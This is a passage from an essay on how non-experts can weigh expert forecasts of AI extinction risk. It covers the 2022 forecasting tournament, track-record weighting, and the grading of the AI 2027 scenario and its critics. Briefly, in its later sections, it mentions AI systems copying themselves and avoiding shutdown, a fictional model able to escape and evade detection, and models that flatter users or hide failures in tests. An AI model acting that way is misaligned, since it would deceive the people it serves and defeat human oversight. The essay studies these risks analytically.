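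Loyalty to one company can't explain why competitors agree, but they may share other interests. Both companies might benefit if customers thought their products powerful, or if new rules were harder for smaller firms to follow. Agreement would be more convincing if it included academics and critics who wouldn't benefit in these ways. Even then, opposed interests would protect only against bias, and rivals who have read the same papers could still make the same mistake.

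Joint papers are also limited because they contain only what everyone involved was willing to sign. A researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 1 per cent and one who puts it at 50 per cent could both want politicians to oversee self-improving AI. Their agreement is some evidence that oversight is sensible, but it doesn't help a novice choose between their estimates.

### What people do with the numbers

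Grace doesn't regard the survey answers as reliable forecasts. She publishes them partly to correct the common assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. Someone who held that assumption should become more worried after reading them.

Some people would worry less about AI if they adopted the average expert's estimate of the risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the audience at a Harvard event with AI researchers surveyed in 2023. Before the event, the audience's mean estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5 per cent, while the researchers' was 16.2 per cent. Adopting the researchers' average would have lowered the audience's estimate by about two-thirds. The comparison is imperfect because the audience had chosen to come and answered a slightly different question, and AI had advanced in the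 two years between the surveys.

Listeners may not defer at all. In Kahan's climate experiment, people judged whether a scientist was an expert partly by whether they liked his conclusion, and they could treat a survey of scientists the same way. A journalist can also choose which result to report. In the 2023 survey, between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, while 68 per cent thought that good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones. A headline with only one of these figures would be accurate but would mislead readers about what AI researchers think.

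## The 2022 extinction tournament and the track records of groups

A survey gives every answer the same weight, however often the person who gave it is right. A novice who knew how often each expert had been right could give more weight to the more accurate ones. Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, because a novice can check them without already trusting someone in the field. For example, a car owner who can't judge a mechanic's choice of repair can still check whether the car starts afterwards.

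A few good track records can also give a novice reason to trust many other people. If a mechanic keeps being right, the apprentices she trained are probably competent too, and her opinion of other mechanics is worth having. A novice who has seen that record for herself then has a reason to trust credentials and agreement among experts. But a juror can't do outside research on how often each expert witness has been right.

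Extinction forecasts are harder to judge because there are no outcomes to check them against. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to get around this by asking the same people about both the next few years and the rest of the century. If those who did best on the short-term questions also agreed with one another about extinction, a novice would have a reason to side with them.

### The tournament

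The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. The superforecasters had the kind of track record Goldman wants. IARPA, a US government agency that funds intelligence research, had sponsored an earlier tournament from 2011 to 2015. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, researchers in that tournament found that tracking people's accuracy can identify forecasters who do substantially better than a baseline.

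Of the 80 experts, 32 specialised in AI. The others worked on biological, nuclear or climate risks, or on long-run risks in general. The 80 were not a random sample of their fields. About 42 per cent of them had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement treat preventing extinction as a priority, so some of the experts may have learned to worry about AI from the same people.

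*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the tournament worked. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups made up entirely of superforecasters or entirely of experts. The organisers later merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, who debated and forecast again. The initial forecasts let the institute compare people's original opinions with their later ones, which an ordinary survey can't do.

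The Forecasting Research Institute designed the incentives to reward accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Forecasts about 2100 can't be scored until then, so participants also predicted what others in the tournament would forecast. The organisers could score these predictions straight away, but a forecaster could do well on them by knowing what the other participants believed, even if those beliefs were wrong.

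The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38 per cent, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024). Both figures are well below Hubinger's estimate of over 10 per cent within a decade.

Months of argument barely changed these opinions. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say this would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing the evidence methodically, but less so if people look for evidence that supports what they already think, and do so more freely when they can't be embarrassed by being proved wrong for decades. They point out that the participants most convinced of the danger from AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. Those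 participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

The extreme long-range forecasts have an innocent explanation, since someone who expects dangerous AI in 2045 has no reason to predict anything dramatic for 2024. This explains less easily why the most worried participants misjudged their colleagues' opinions. Fatigue may also have contributed. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and some participants later said they had lost energy by the time the two groups met.

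### Who was more accurate

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the two groups on these questions, which covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. Four of the questions were about standard tests of AI systems or the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems performed at gold-medal level on the Olympiad in July 2025.

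| What AI systems achieved | Probability experts had given it | Probability superforecasters had given it |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

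The experts did better on all four questions. To measure by how much, a novice can treat each group as a single forecaster and divide the probability the experts gave to what happened by the probability the superforecasters gave it. For the Olympiad result, that is 8.6% / 2.3%, or about 3.7. The four results are far from independent, because one surprise, the speed at which language models improved, probably explains all of them. She therefore can't multiply the four ratios, which would give about 65 and look like strong evidence that the experts understood AI progress better. Together, the results may be worth little more than a single ratio of between two and four.

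Superforecasters also did poorly in an experiment that Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that they and AI experts both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH. Steinhardt found that the true scores fell in the far tail of the range both groups had predicted.

Specialists did worse than superforecasters on climate technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the experts had predicted 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million. Specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, and they were right about AI but wrong about hydrogen.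 Their success with AI could therefore come from knowing the field or from an enthusiasm for their own subject that happened to make their forecasts more accurate.

Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly equivalent to finishing 97th in a field of 100 instead of in the middle. A novice therefore has good reason to prefer either group's forecasts to her own.

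However, individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules. One rule assumed that nothing would change, and the other continued the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits such rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not outperform the rule that continued the trend.

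The institute then checked whether participants' accuracy on the resolved questions was correlated with their estimates of various risks by 2100, and found that the correlations were all close to zero. So a novice who asked only the most accurate quarter of participants about extinction would have heard similar estimates to one who asked only the least accurate quarter.

That result is disappointing but not conclusive. Only 38 questions had answers, and they covered hydrogen and bioweapons as well as AI, so someone who understood AI very well could still have had a mediocre score. The participants were also similarly accurate, which makes any link between accuracy and opinion hard to find.

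### Sceptics and worried experts

Scott Alexander suggested that the stalemate may have persisted because many participants had never encountered the argument that AI could cause human extinction, and couldn't absorb it in a couple of months while also considering a dozen other questions. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a smaller project that tested this idea in April and May 2023.

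The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI. It found the worried experts through the effective altruism movement and the staff of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funded the project. Over eight weeks, both groups read, argued online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median worried expert spent 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain much of the disagreement.

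The question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. Besides extinction, this included a collapse that would keep the world's population below a million, or its economy below a trillion dollars a year, for at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. The debate may not have caused that fall, since three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the growing attention politicians and the public had paid to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model.

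Participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and could change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. If everyone revised their estimates as they said they would after learning the answer, the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried expert would shrink, on average, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

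Such an important question can make so little expected difference because people who could predict a large shift in their view would already have made it. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who starts at 25 per cent and thinks a certain event has a one in five chance of happening. Her estimate would fall to 6.2 per cent if it happened and rise to 29.7 per cent if it didn't. Weighted by their chances, these figures average 25 per cent, which is where she began. Some participants may therefore change their minds a great deal by 2030, even though nobody can say now which way.

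The two groups disagreed much less about the next thousand years. The median sceptic gave a 30 per cent chance that in that time AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people very unhappy, and the median worried expert gave 40 per cent. Both groups put the chance of AI that outperforms humans in nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100 at about 90 per cent. They disagreed about when AI would go on to replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median worried expert expected this by 2045, but the median sceptic said 2450.

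These dates reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried experts started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. They were also more willing to trust an argument with many theoretical steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems.

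Some sceptics who gave low probabilities still took the risk seriously. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one of them wrote. Another thought governments should respond to a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that killed 60 per cent of humanity in the same way as to a 25 per cent chance. For a legislator deciding what to do about AI, the disagreement may therefore matter less than it appears to from the numbers.

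The institute has since set up LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, to collect expert predictions of AI progress repeatedly. This should give a novice more resolved questions than a single tournament can. A reader who commented on the announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, liked its summaries of the experts' reasoning but doubted that experts were accurate enough for their dates to be very informative. Repeated predictions should eventually settle that doubt for AI progress, but not for catastrophe. In 2026 the institute reported that a panel of experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3 per cent. If none has happened by then, a forecast of 3 per cent will look about as good as theirs.

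### What a novice learns from quiet years

Suppose one expert puts the risk of extinction by 2100 at 10 per cent and another puts it at 0.1 per cent. In 2026 that leaves 74 years. Suppose also, for simplicity, that each expert thinks the risk is the same every year. If the total risk is R, the chance of getting through ten years safely is

(1 − R)^(10/74).

For the worried expert this is 0.9^(10/74) ≈ 0.9859, and for the other it is 0.999^(10/74) ≈ 0.9999. The likelihood ratio after ten uneventful years is

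0.9999 / 0.9859 ≈ 1.014.

The odds between the two experts change by about 1.4 per cent, although one thinks the danger is a hundred times greater than the other does. A novice who first thought them equally likely to be right would now give the calmer expert a 50.4 per cent chance of being right and the other 49.6 per cent.

The tournament's own medians are closer together, so the years since 2022 provide even less evidence about which is more accurate. Four years without extinction are only about 1.001 times as probable if the risk by 2100 is 0.38 per cent as they are if the risk is 3 per cent.

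The assumption of a constant yearly risk matters, because if the danger begins only when AI systems become far more capable than people, safe years before then are no evidence against it. Safe years up to 2045 would count more heavily against the view that most of the danger will come before 2045. An expert who says when the danger should arrive gives a novice more to check than one who gives only a total risk for the century.

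### Weights that never move

A novice can also use track records to adjust how much weight to give each expert, rather than to pick just one. Computer scientists call this technique prediction with expert advice. Huang mentions in *Track Records* that Herrmann has proposed it for political decisions and that Schurz defends a related strategy of imitating whoever has done best so far.

The novice starts by giving each expert a weight of 1 and takes the weighted average of their forecasts as her own. Whenever a question is settled, she lowers each expert's weight according to the size of their error. In the simplest version, she halves the weight of anyone who was wrong. If one expert gets one question out of five wrong and another gets four wrong, their weights fall to 1/2 and 1/16, and the better expert now has eight-ninths of the weight in her forecast. She needs to know nothing about the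 subject except which answers turned out to be correct.

Mathematicians can prove that this works. They define the novice's regret as her total error minus the total error of whichever expert turns out to have done best. Say there are N experts and T settled questions, and she scores each error from 0 to 1 by squaring the difference between the forecast and what happened. If she chooses the size of the cuts to suit T, then

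regret ≤ √(T × ln N / 2),

where ln is the natural logarithm. With two experts and 38 settled questions, the right-hand side is about 3.6, or roughly 0.1 per question. With a thousand questions it is about 18.6, which is less than 0.02 per question. The longer the record, the closer she must come to matching the better expert, and this holds even if somebody chooses the questions to trip her up.

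When no questions are settled, T is 0 and so is the limit on regret. The proof still holds, but it is useless. Every expert keeps the starting weight of 1, so the novice's forecast of extinction is the simple average of the experts' forecasts.

She might create questions that can be settled sooner by asking each January whether AI will cause extinction that year, but this doesn't help much. An expert who gives a 10 per cent chance by 2100 would put the risk for one year at about 0.14 per cent. If extinction didn't happen that year, the expert's penalty would be 0.0014 squared, or about two in a million. Someone who always answered zero would lose no weight unless extinction happened, and then nobody would be alive to adjust the weights.

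She could instead use the weights the experts received on questions about AI benchmarks. But the proof covers only the questions the experts are scored on, so it doesn't show that the best forecaster of mathematics benchmark scores is also the best forecaster of extinction. It also guarantees only that she will do nearly as well as the best expert available, and the tournament suggests that even good forecasters may do worse than a rule that always predicts no change. She can protect herself by adding this rule to her list of experts, where it will gain weight on questions about hydrogen and lose weight on questions about AI.

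### When experts use one another's records

Even perfect track records could mislead people if the experts act on them too early. Huang shows this with a computer model in which a community of scientists tries to find out how often a biased coin lands heads. They consider six possible answers, from never to always in steps of 20 per cent. Each scientist tosses the coin once per round and updates her beliefs, some with larger random errors than others.

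Everyone can see how well everyone else has predicted the tosses so far, which is more complete information than any real novice has. A scientist who forecasts a 30 per cent chance of heads scores 0.91 if the coin lands tails and 0.51 if it lands heads, and her track record is her average score.

Huang compares two versions of the model, averaging over 600 runs of 100 rounds each. In the basic version, scientists rank one another by track record but form beliefs only from their own tosses. The most highly regarded scientists soon tend to be the most accurate. In the other version, each scientist also adjusts her beliefs towards those of the colleagues with the best records. This makes the community less accurate and reputation a much poorer guide to who is right.

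After a few tosses, some scientists have good records by luck, and their colleagues copy them. Later tosses do little to expose the mistake, because by then most people hold similar beliefs and so make similar predictions. If the coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, even a long series of tosses will barely distinguish a scientist who believes the figure is 70 per cent from one who believes it is 72.

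Huang tries two remedies. When the scientists wait for 50 tosses before listening to anyone, their accuracy improves greatly, although reputation still becomes less informative once they start copying. When half of them choose whom to listen to at random, accuracy improves only modestly, because they sometimes listen to people who are wrong. Waiting is often impractical because some subjects offer few predictions to check. Individual scientists also have little reason to consult colleagues with poor records, even if the community would benefit.

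In another model, by Bruner and Holman, scientists learn slowly whom to consult and see only the results of the people they ask. The outcome is better, because the most reliable scientists end up doing the research and the others follow them. Huang concludes that the result depends on how quickly and widely people learn about track records, and on how free they are to ignore their colleagues. Neither model shows how often real sciences go wrong in this way.

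A novice who defers to the most admired people in a field can suffer from this problem, even though she doesn't contribute to it if she only listens, since her opinion affects no scientist. AI researchers who became famous for an early success and then shaped what others believed could keep their reputations even if that success was luck. The tournament gives some protection because the institute recorded everyone's forecasts before they met. In Huang's terms, it could see who disagreed before anyone could copy.

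### Whether the skill carries over

The best reason to trust superforecasters about extinction is that their skill seems to be general. They usually have no expertise in the subjects they forecast, so their success in earlier tournaments must have come from good habits, such as asking how often similar things have happened before. There is no obvious reason why these habits would fail on questions about 2100. In the follow-up project, the sceptics also put in far more hours than the worried experts, so it is hard to accuse them of dismissing the danger without thinking about it.

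A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* made the case more forcefully. He argued that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, so when one fails to persuade clever people with good track records, outsiders should conclude that it isn't good enough. He added that people who work on AI safety have more reason to be biased, because if they are right they are among the most important people in history, while superforecasters would lose little by admitting that the risk was 2 per cent after all.

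The best reason not to trust superforecasters is that they acquired their skill on questions whose answers came quickly. Forecasters who assume that things will go on much as before are right about most subjects, so they do well in tournaments, but this assumption fails when something unprecedented happens. Superforecasters gave the Olympiad result a 2.3 per cent chance, even though it was only three years away.

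Another commenter had already suggested that the worried experts need long arguments because anyone who predicts something that has never happened must explain why the future will differ from the past, while a sceptic can simply point to the past. The critic of long arguments agreed that this was probably why, but denied that it solved the worried experts' problem. The explanation does, however, weaken the evidence from the superforecasters' disbelief. Suppose, for illustration, that because they distrust all arguments of this sort, they would be unmoved 95 per cent of the time if the danger were imaginary and 80 per cent of the time if it were real. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.8 ≈ 1.19, so their disbelief should reassure a novice only slightly.

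The experts' better record on AI doesn't transfer easily either. The sceptics in the follow-up project already expected extremely capable AI by 2100. They disagreed with the worried experts about how such systems would behave and how quickly they could take power from people, and a mathematics test is no evidence about either question. A novice can fairly conclude that superforecasters have underestimated the pace of AI progress, and should discount any reassurance that depends on slow progress. But the record on benchmarks is no reason to discount a superforecaster's reassurance when it rests on other grounds, such as the difficulty of killing every human being.

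*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls extending track-record methods to distant questions "an open problem". More of the tournament's questions will be settled in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The experts gave this a 9 per cent chance and the superforecasters 1 per cent. If Bostrom says so, the experts will have given the outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will have given the outcome only 0.99 / 0.91 ≈ 1.09 times the probability that the experts did. Either way, the novice will learn which group better predicted when AGI would arrive, or at least when Bostrom would say it had.

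## AI 2027, its critics and the track records of individuals

Everyone in the 2022 tournament answered the same questions, and the organisers scored everyone in the same way. Most people who warn or reassure the public about AI choose their own questions and often grade their own answers. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025) is a detailed story about how AI might develop. It shows what a novice can learn from such a forecast, because the group invited others to check it and has since graded it twice itself.

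### What the scenario predicted

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the AI 2027 scenario with Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, the blogger Scott Alexander and Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the think tank RAND's all-time forecasting leaderboard. It follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In 2025 AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, are impressive but unreliable. In 2026 OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research, and China's government starts to merge the country's AI companies. During 2027 AI systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at everything. In one ending, OpenBrain slows down and people stay in control. In the other, AI kills nearly everyone.

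A layperson can check many of the details in AI 2027, including OpenBrain's revenue, a 30 per cent rise in the stock market in 2026 and a protest of 10,000 people in Washington. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an AXRP podcast interview, Lifland said that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that specific ones are worth making even when each is unlikely.

The details in AI 2027 up to the end of 2026 mostly extend existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. The story after that, including the frightening part, depends on AI speeding up AI research, which the AI Futures Project calls much less predictable. So even a perfect score for 2025 and 2026 would mainly show that the team is good at extending trends.

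### The authors' own grades

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that AI progress overall was about 65 per cent as fast as they had forecast. One of the worst results was on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. They had expected the best score to rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, not in June as they had predicted. Its annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above their prediction of $18 billion.

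The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions into categories before averaging. Counting each prediction separately would have given a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent. They rejected this method because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power and would have dominated the result. Their argument is reasonable, and grouping the predictions gave them a lower grade.

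Another of the authors' results depends on which forecast they graded. METR measures the longest coding tasks, in skilled human working time, that AI systems can complete at least 80% of the time. Progress on this measure was 1.04 times as fast as the authors' 2025 model had predicted, but only 0.66 times as fast as the line on their published graph, which contained an error. A novice who saw only one of these figures would get a very different impression depending on which one it was.

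In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the overall grade to between 70 and 90 per cent. The team disclosed that it had dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, and there is a case for grading recent progress on recent predictions. But a reader can't tell how much of the improvement came from faster progress and how much from the changed set of predictions.

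The scenario did worse on politics, as did the earlier predictions that Nardo reviewed. The team found no sign that China had merged its AI companies. The scenario's biggest error was about how much the public would care about AI, though the team wondered whether it had chosen the wrong survey to measure this.

### Grades from other people

Outsiders have not judged the scenario more harshly. A forum post, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), found that the scenario's August 2025 milestones had been met by the end of September. The scenario came out in April, so about four months of predicted progress took five, or 80 per cent of the predicted pace. The post also notes that these predictions were the easiest to verify.

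Laypeople can check the scenario's revenue prediction without relying on anyone's overall grade of the scenario. It gave OpenBrain $35 billion in revenue for 2026. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue was running at over $40 billion a year by August, up from $13 billion the previous August. That is an annual rate based on recent months, not a total for 2026, but it shows that the prediction was roughly right.

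Other forecasters made errors similar to the team's. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey of predictions for the same year. Respondents also overestimated SWE-bench scores, predicting 88 per cent by the end of 2025 when the result was 81, and AI companies earned about twice as much as respondents expected. Epoch AI wrote the analysis with the AI Futures Project, so it isn't an independent check.

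### Marcus and LeCun by the same standard

On January 1, 2025, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, published 25 predictions for the year in his newsletter. LeCun has mostly made his predictions in interviews. The table shows scores for a selection of predictions from both sides. A prediction counts only if a result that anyone could look up would show it to be wrong.

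| Prediction | Made by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | AI Futures Project | Failed (74.5%) |
| $18 billion in annual revenue for the leading company in 2025 | AI Futures Project | Came true |
| China starts to merge its AI companies in mid-2026 | AI Futures Project | Failed, as far as outsiders can tell |
| No artificial general intelligence in 2025 | Marcus | Came true |
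| AI agents remain unreliable in 2025, except perhaps in narrow uses | Marcus | Broadly true |
| Valuations of big AI companies could well start to fall in 2025 | Marcus | Failed, if "could well" can fail |
| Deep learning is "hitting a wall" (2022) | Marcus | Too vague to score |
| A model trained only on text will never learn that pushing a table moves the things on it (2022) | LeCun | Failed |
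| By 2030 nobody sensible will build AI systems around today's kind of language model (2025) | LeCun | Open |

Marcus's successes were mostly predictions that things would stay as they were. The tournament showed how hard it is to beat a rule that predicts no change, so these successes are weak evidence of special insight. Some of the scenario's successes are also weak evidence. Lifland and Kokotajlo concede that one passage about how companies train models was already true when they published it.

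AI 2027 and Marcus both predicted that agents would be unreliable, so the prediction can't help a novice choose between them. Marcus's prediction is also hard to score exactly because he made an exception for narrow uses. By September 2025 Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was bringing in revenue at a rate of over $500 million a year, but people could disagree about whether programming is a narrow use.

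LeCun's failed prediction is more revealing. He made it on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022 to illustrate his claim that a machine can't learn about the physical world from text. GPT-4 could answer questions like his 14 months later. LeCun might reply that a right answer doesn't prove understanding, but a novice would then need to know what would prove it. The failure should lower a novice's trust in his claims about what language models will never do.

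Marcus has also agreed to a test with fixed terms. At the end of 2024 he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, listed ten tasks and bet on whether AI could do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if he loses, and Brundage will give $20,000 if Brundage loses. The stakes are weak evidence of Marcus's confidence, because the bet is worth taking if he thinks he has more than a one in 11 chance of winning.

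Betting works less well for claims about danger. A commenter on a forum post about *AI 2027* offered to bet up to $10,000 against the early arrival of advanced AI, but recognised that such bets don't suit people who expect doom or utopia soon afterwards, since they would have little use for the winnings.

### How a good record can mislead

Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster began with a blog post he wrote in 2021 about what AI would look like in 2026. He foresaw $100 million training runs, American controls on chip exports and models that reason step by step, all more than a year before ChatGPT. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that a reader who missed the post's date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following years. But Alexander is a co-author of AI 2027, and he praised the 2021 post after seeing how its predictions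 turned out.

People notice the forecasters who succeed and forget the others. If 1,000 people answered ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, about one of them would probably get all ten right, and that person would look like a skilled forecaster. Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions were more specific than yes-or-no answers, which makes luck a weaker explanation, but nobody knows how many similar posts failed and disappeared.

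A novice can avoid much of this problem by ignoring the forecast that made someone famous and scoring the next one. Kokotajlo has done fairly well by this test, since AI has moved in the direction he described, though more slowly than he predicted. The test would also be fair to a sceptic known for predicting that a particular technology would disappoint.

Vague wording can let a failed prediction count as a success. AI 2027 claimed that companies would update their models "frequently" instead of finishing them. Lifland and Kokotajlo noted that releases had become more frequent, but one reader had taken the word to mean new training every day or week and gave them a B or B minus. Companies' predictions can be even vaguer. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but has to work out what the company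 means by "powerful AI" from several of its statements before the prediction can be tested.

Some graders of AI forecasts are strict. A two-year scorecard for *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecast of rapid AI progress, marks his prediction of a lasting American lead in algorithms as wrong. It does not count AI revenue as a success, despite favourable headlines, because revenue was well behind his rough projection. It lists his prediction of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, as pending.

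Revised dates are harder to judge. A good forecaster should change a forecast in response to evidence, but someone who changes it often can later point to whichever version came closest. When the scenario appeared, its authors thought 2027 was the *most likely* year for human-level AI, but their medians, the dates by which they gave it an even chance of having arrived, were later. By February 2026 Kokotajlo's median for AI that fully automates coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. On 10 November the AI Futures Project published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

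Whether superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027 will be a lopsided test, like the tournament's question about Bostrom. Suppose one forecaster gives it a 25 per cent chance and a sceptic gives it 1 per cent. If it arrives, the evidence will favour the forecaster by a factor of 0.25 / 0.01 = 25, but if it doesn't, the evidence will favour the sceptic by a factor of only 0.99 / 0.75 = 1.32. People who laugh at "AI 2027" in January 2028 because superhuman AI hasn't arrived will be giving that fact too much weight.

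In August 2026 the AI Futures Project also announced that its forecasts would now assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Some of its members had already been assuming this, but the project hadn't made it clear. If governments slow AI down, a missed date will no longer count against the forecast. The condition makes sense for people who want such a slowdown, but it gives a novice another point to argue about before she can score a forecast.

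### Should old errors count against Yudkowsky?

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel used Yudkowsky's track record to question his recent claim that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel thought that newcomers were taking this claim too much on trust. He argued that they shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky more than to anyone else who was clever and had spent a long time on the subject.

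Garfinkel gave two examples of predictions by Yudkowsky that clearly failed. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology, which would build machines atom by atom, to arrive by 2010 and wipe out humanity by default. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build AI that surpassed humans, probably by about 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel's other examples are more open to dispute. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers in a basement having a deep insight and building a machine that could rewrite itself. AI companies have since made progress mainly by using enormous amounts of data and computing power.

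Some readers compared citing the nanotechnology example to digging up a bad school essay. Garfinkel replied that schoolchildren don't usually found an organisation and spend years acting on their bad essays. He also thought the old belief was strikingly similar to the new one, since each was a prediction that a new technology would soon kill everyone.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo made a stronger objection, arguing that people who break new ground make big claims, so "a mixed track record is the price of entry", and that most people with cleaner records have never claimed anything important. He added that the effective altruism community had moved strongly toward Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade. Garfinkel answered that having an idea first doesn't make someone the best judge of how likely it is to be true. Pioneers can become attached to their theories, he said, and some are early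 only because they were confident before the evidence justified it.

Ngo wanted people to correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and then still give his outlook a lot of weight. In his example, Yudkowsky is 90 per cent confident of some key claims and other researchers give them 10 per cent. Someone who halves Yudkowsky's figure and gives him 30 per cent of the weight gets

0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.205.

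That is about twice the other researchers' figure, and Ngo thought a factor of two would rarely change a decision about which AI safety research to fund. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, replied that near-certainty can change decisions enormously. If AI had a 99.99 per cent chance of killing everyone, work to prevent extinction by a pandemic would matter in only one future out of 10,000. If the chance were 50 per cent, it would matter in half of them. (Shah had heard the 99.99 per cent figure second hand and became less sure of it during the discussion.)

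Ngo's advice suits a researcher looking for ideas, but a voter who wants to know how likely extinction is needs an answer to Garfinkel's question. Garfinkel's list can't provide one. He called his examples "cherry-picked" and acknowledged that a full review would make Yudkowsky look better. Anyone who has made bold predictions for 20 years will have made several bad ones, so a critic could find them whether or not the person was reliable. Garfinkel later conceded that he hadn't done enough to support his main conclusion.

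Garfinkel's list does count against the claim, which he kept hearing, that Yudkowsky's record is exceptionally good. It also gives a novice a reason to trust Yudkowsky's near-certainty about extinction less than his arguments. His two clear failures were predictions about when a technology would arrive, so they don't show that people could control it. But in both cases theoretical arguments had made him too confident, and his near-certainty about extinction also relies on such arguments.

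### From capability to danger

A catastrophe like the one in the scenario requires at least three things. AI must become powerful enough, it must escape human control, and people must fail to stop it. The probability of all three is

P(powerful) × P(uncontrolled, if powerful) × P(not stopped, if both).

A forecaster's good record on AI capabilities may settle little about the risk of catastrophe. In an invented example, a forecaster and a novice each estimate that risk by multiplying three probabilities, the first of which concerns capabilities. The forecaster's numbers are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, which give a 22.5 per cent chance of catastrophe. The novice's are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.5, which give 1.5 per cent. After seeing that the forecaster has been right about AI progress for years, the novice raises her first number to 0.8. Her estimate of the risk more than doubles, to 4 per cent, but it is still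 far below 22.5 per cent because the record gives her no reason to change the other two numbers.

The AI Futures Project makes the same distinction in its story. In January 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds that a new model might be able to escape, copy itself and avoid detection. The project adds that this shows only what the model can do, not what it would want to do.

They have little track record on the second number. They predicted that AI models would flatter users and sometimes hide their failures in staged tests, and a novice can check these predictions. But a reader of Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading post pointed out that nobody can grade a claim that a model is safely aligned until something goes badly wrong. The third number depends on how governments and the public respond, and the scenario's predictions about China and public concern were among its least accurate. They had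 expected the public to care more by now than their chosen survey shows. If that means they were too optimistic about how quickly people would notice AI, the third number might be higher than they think.

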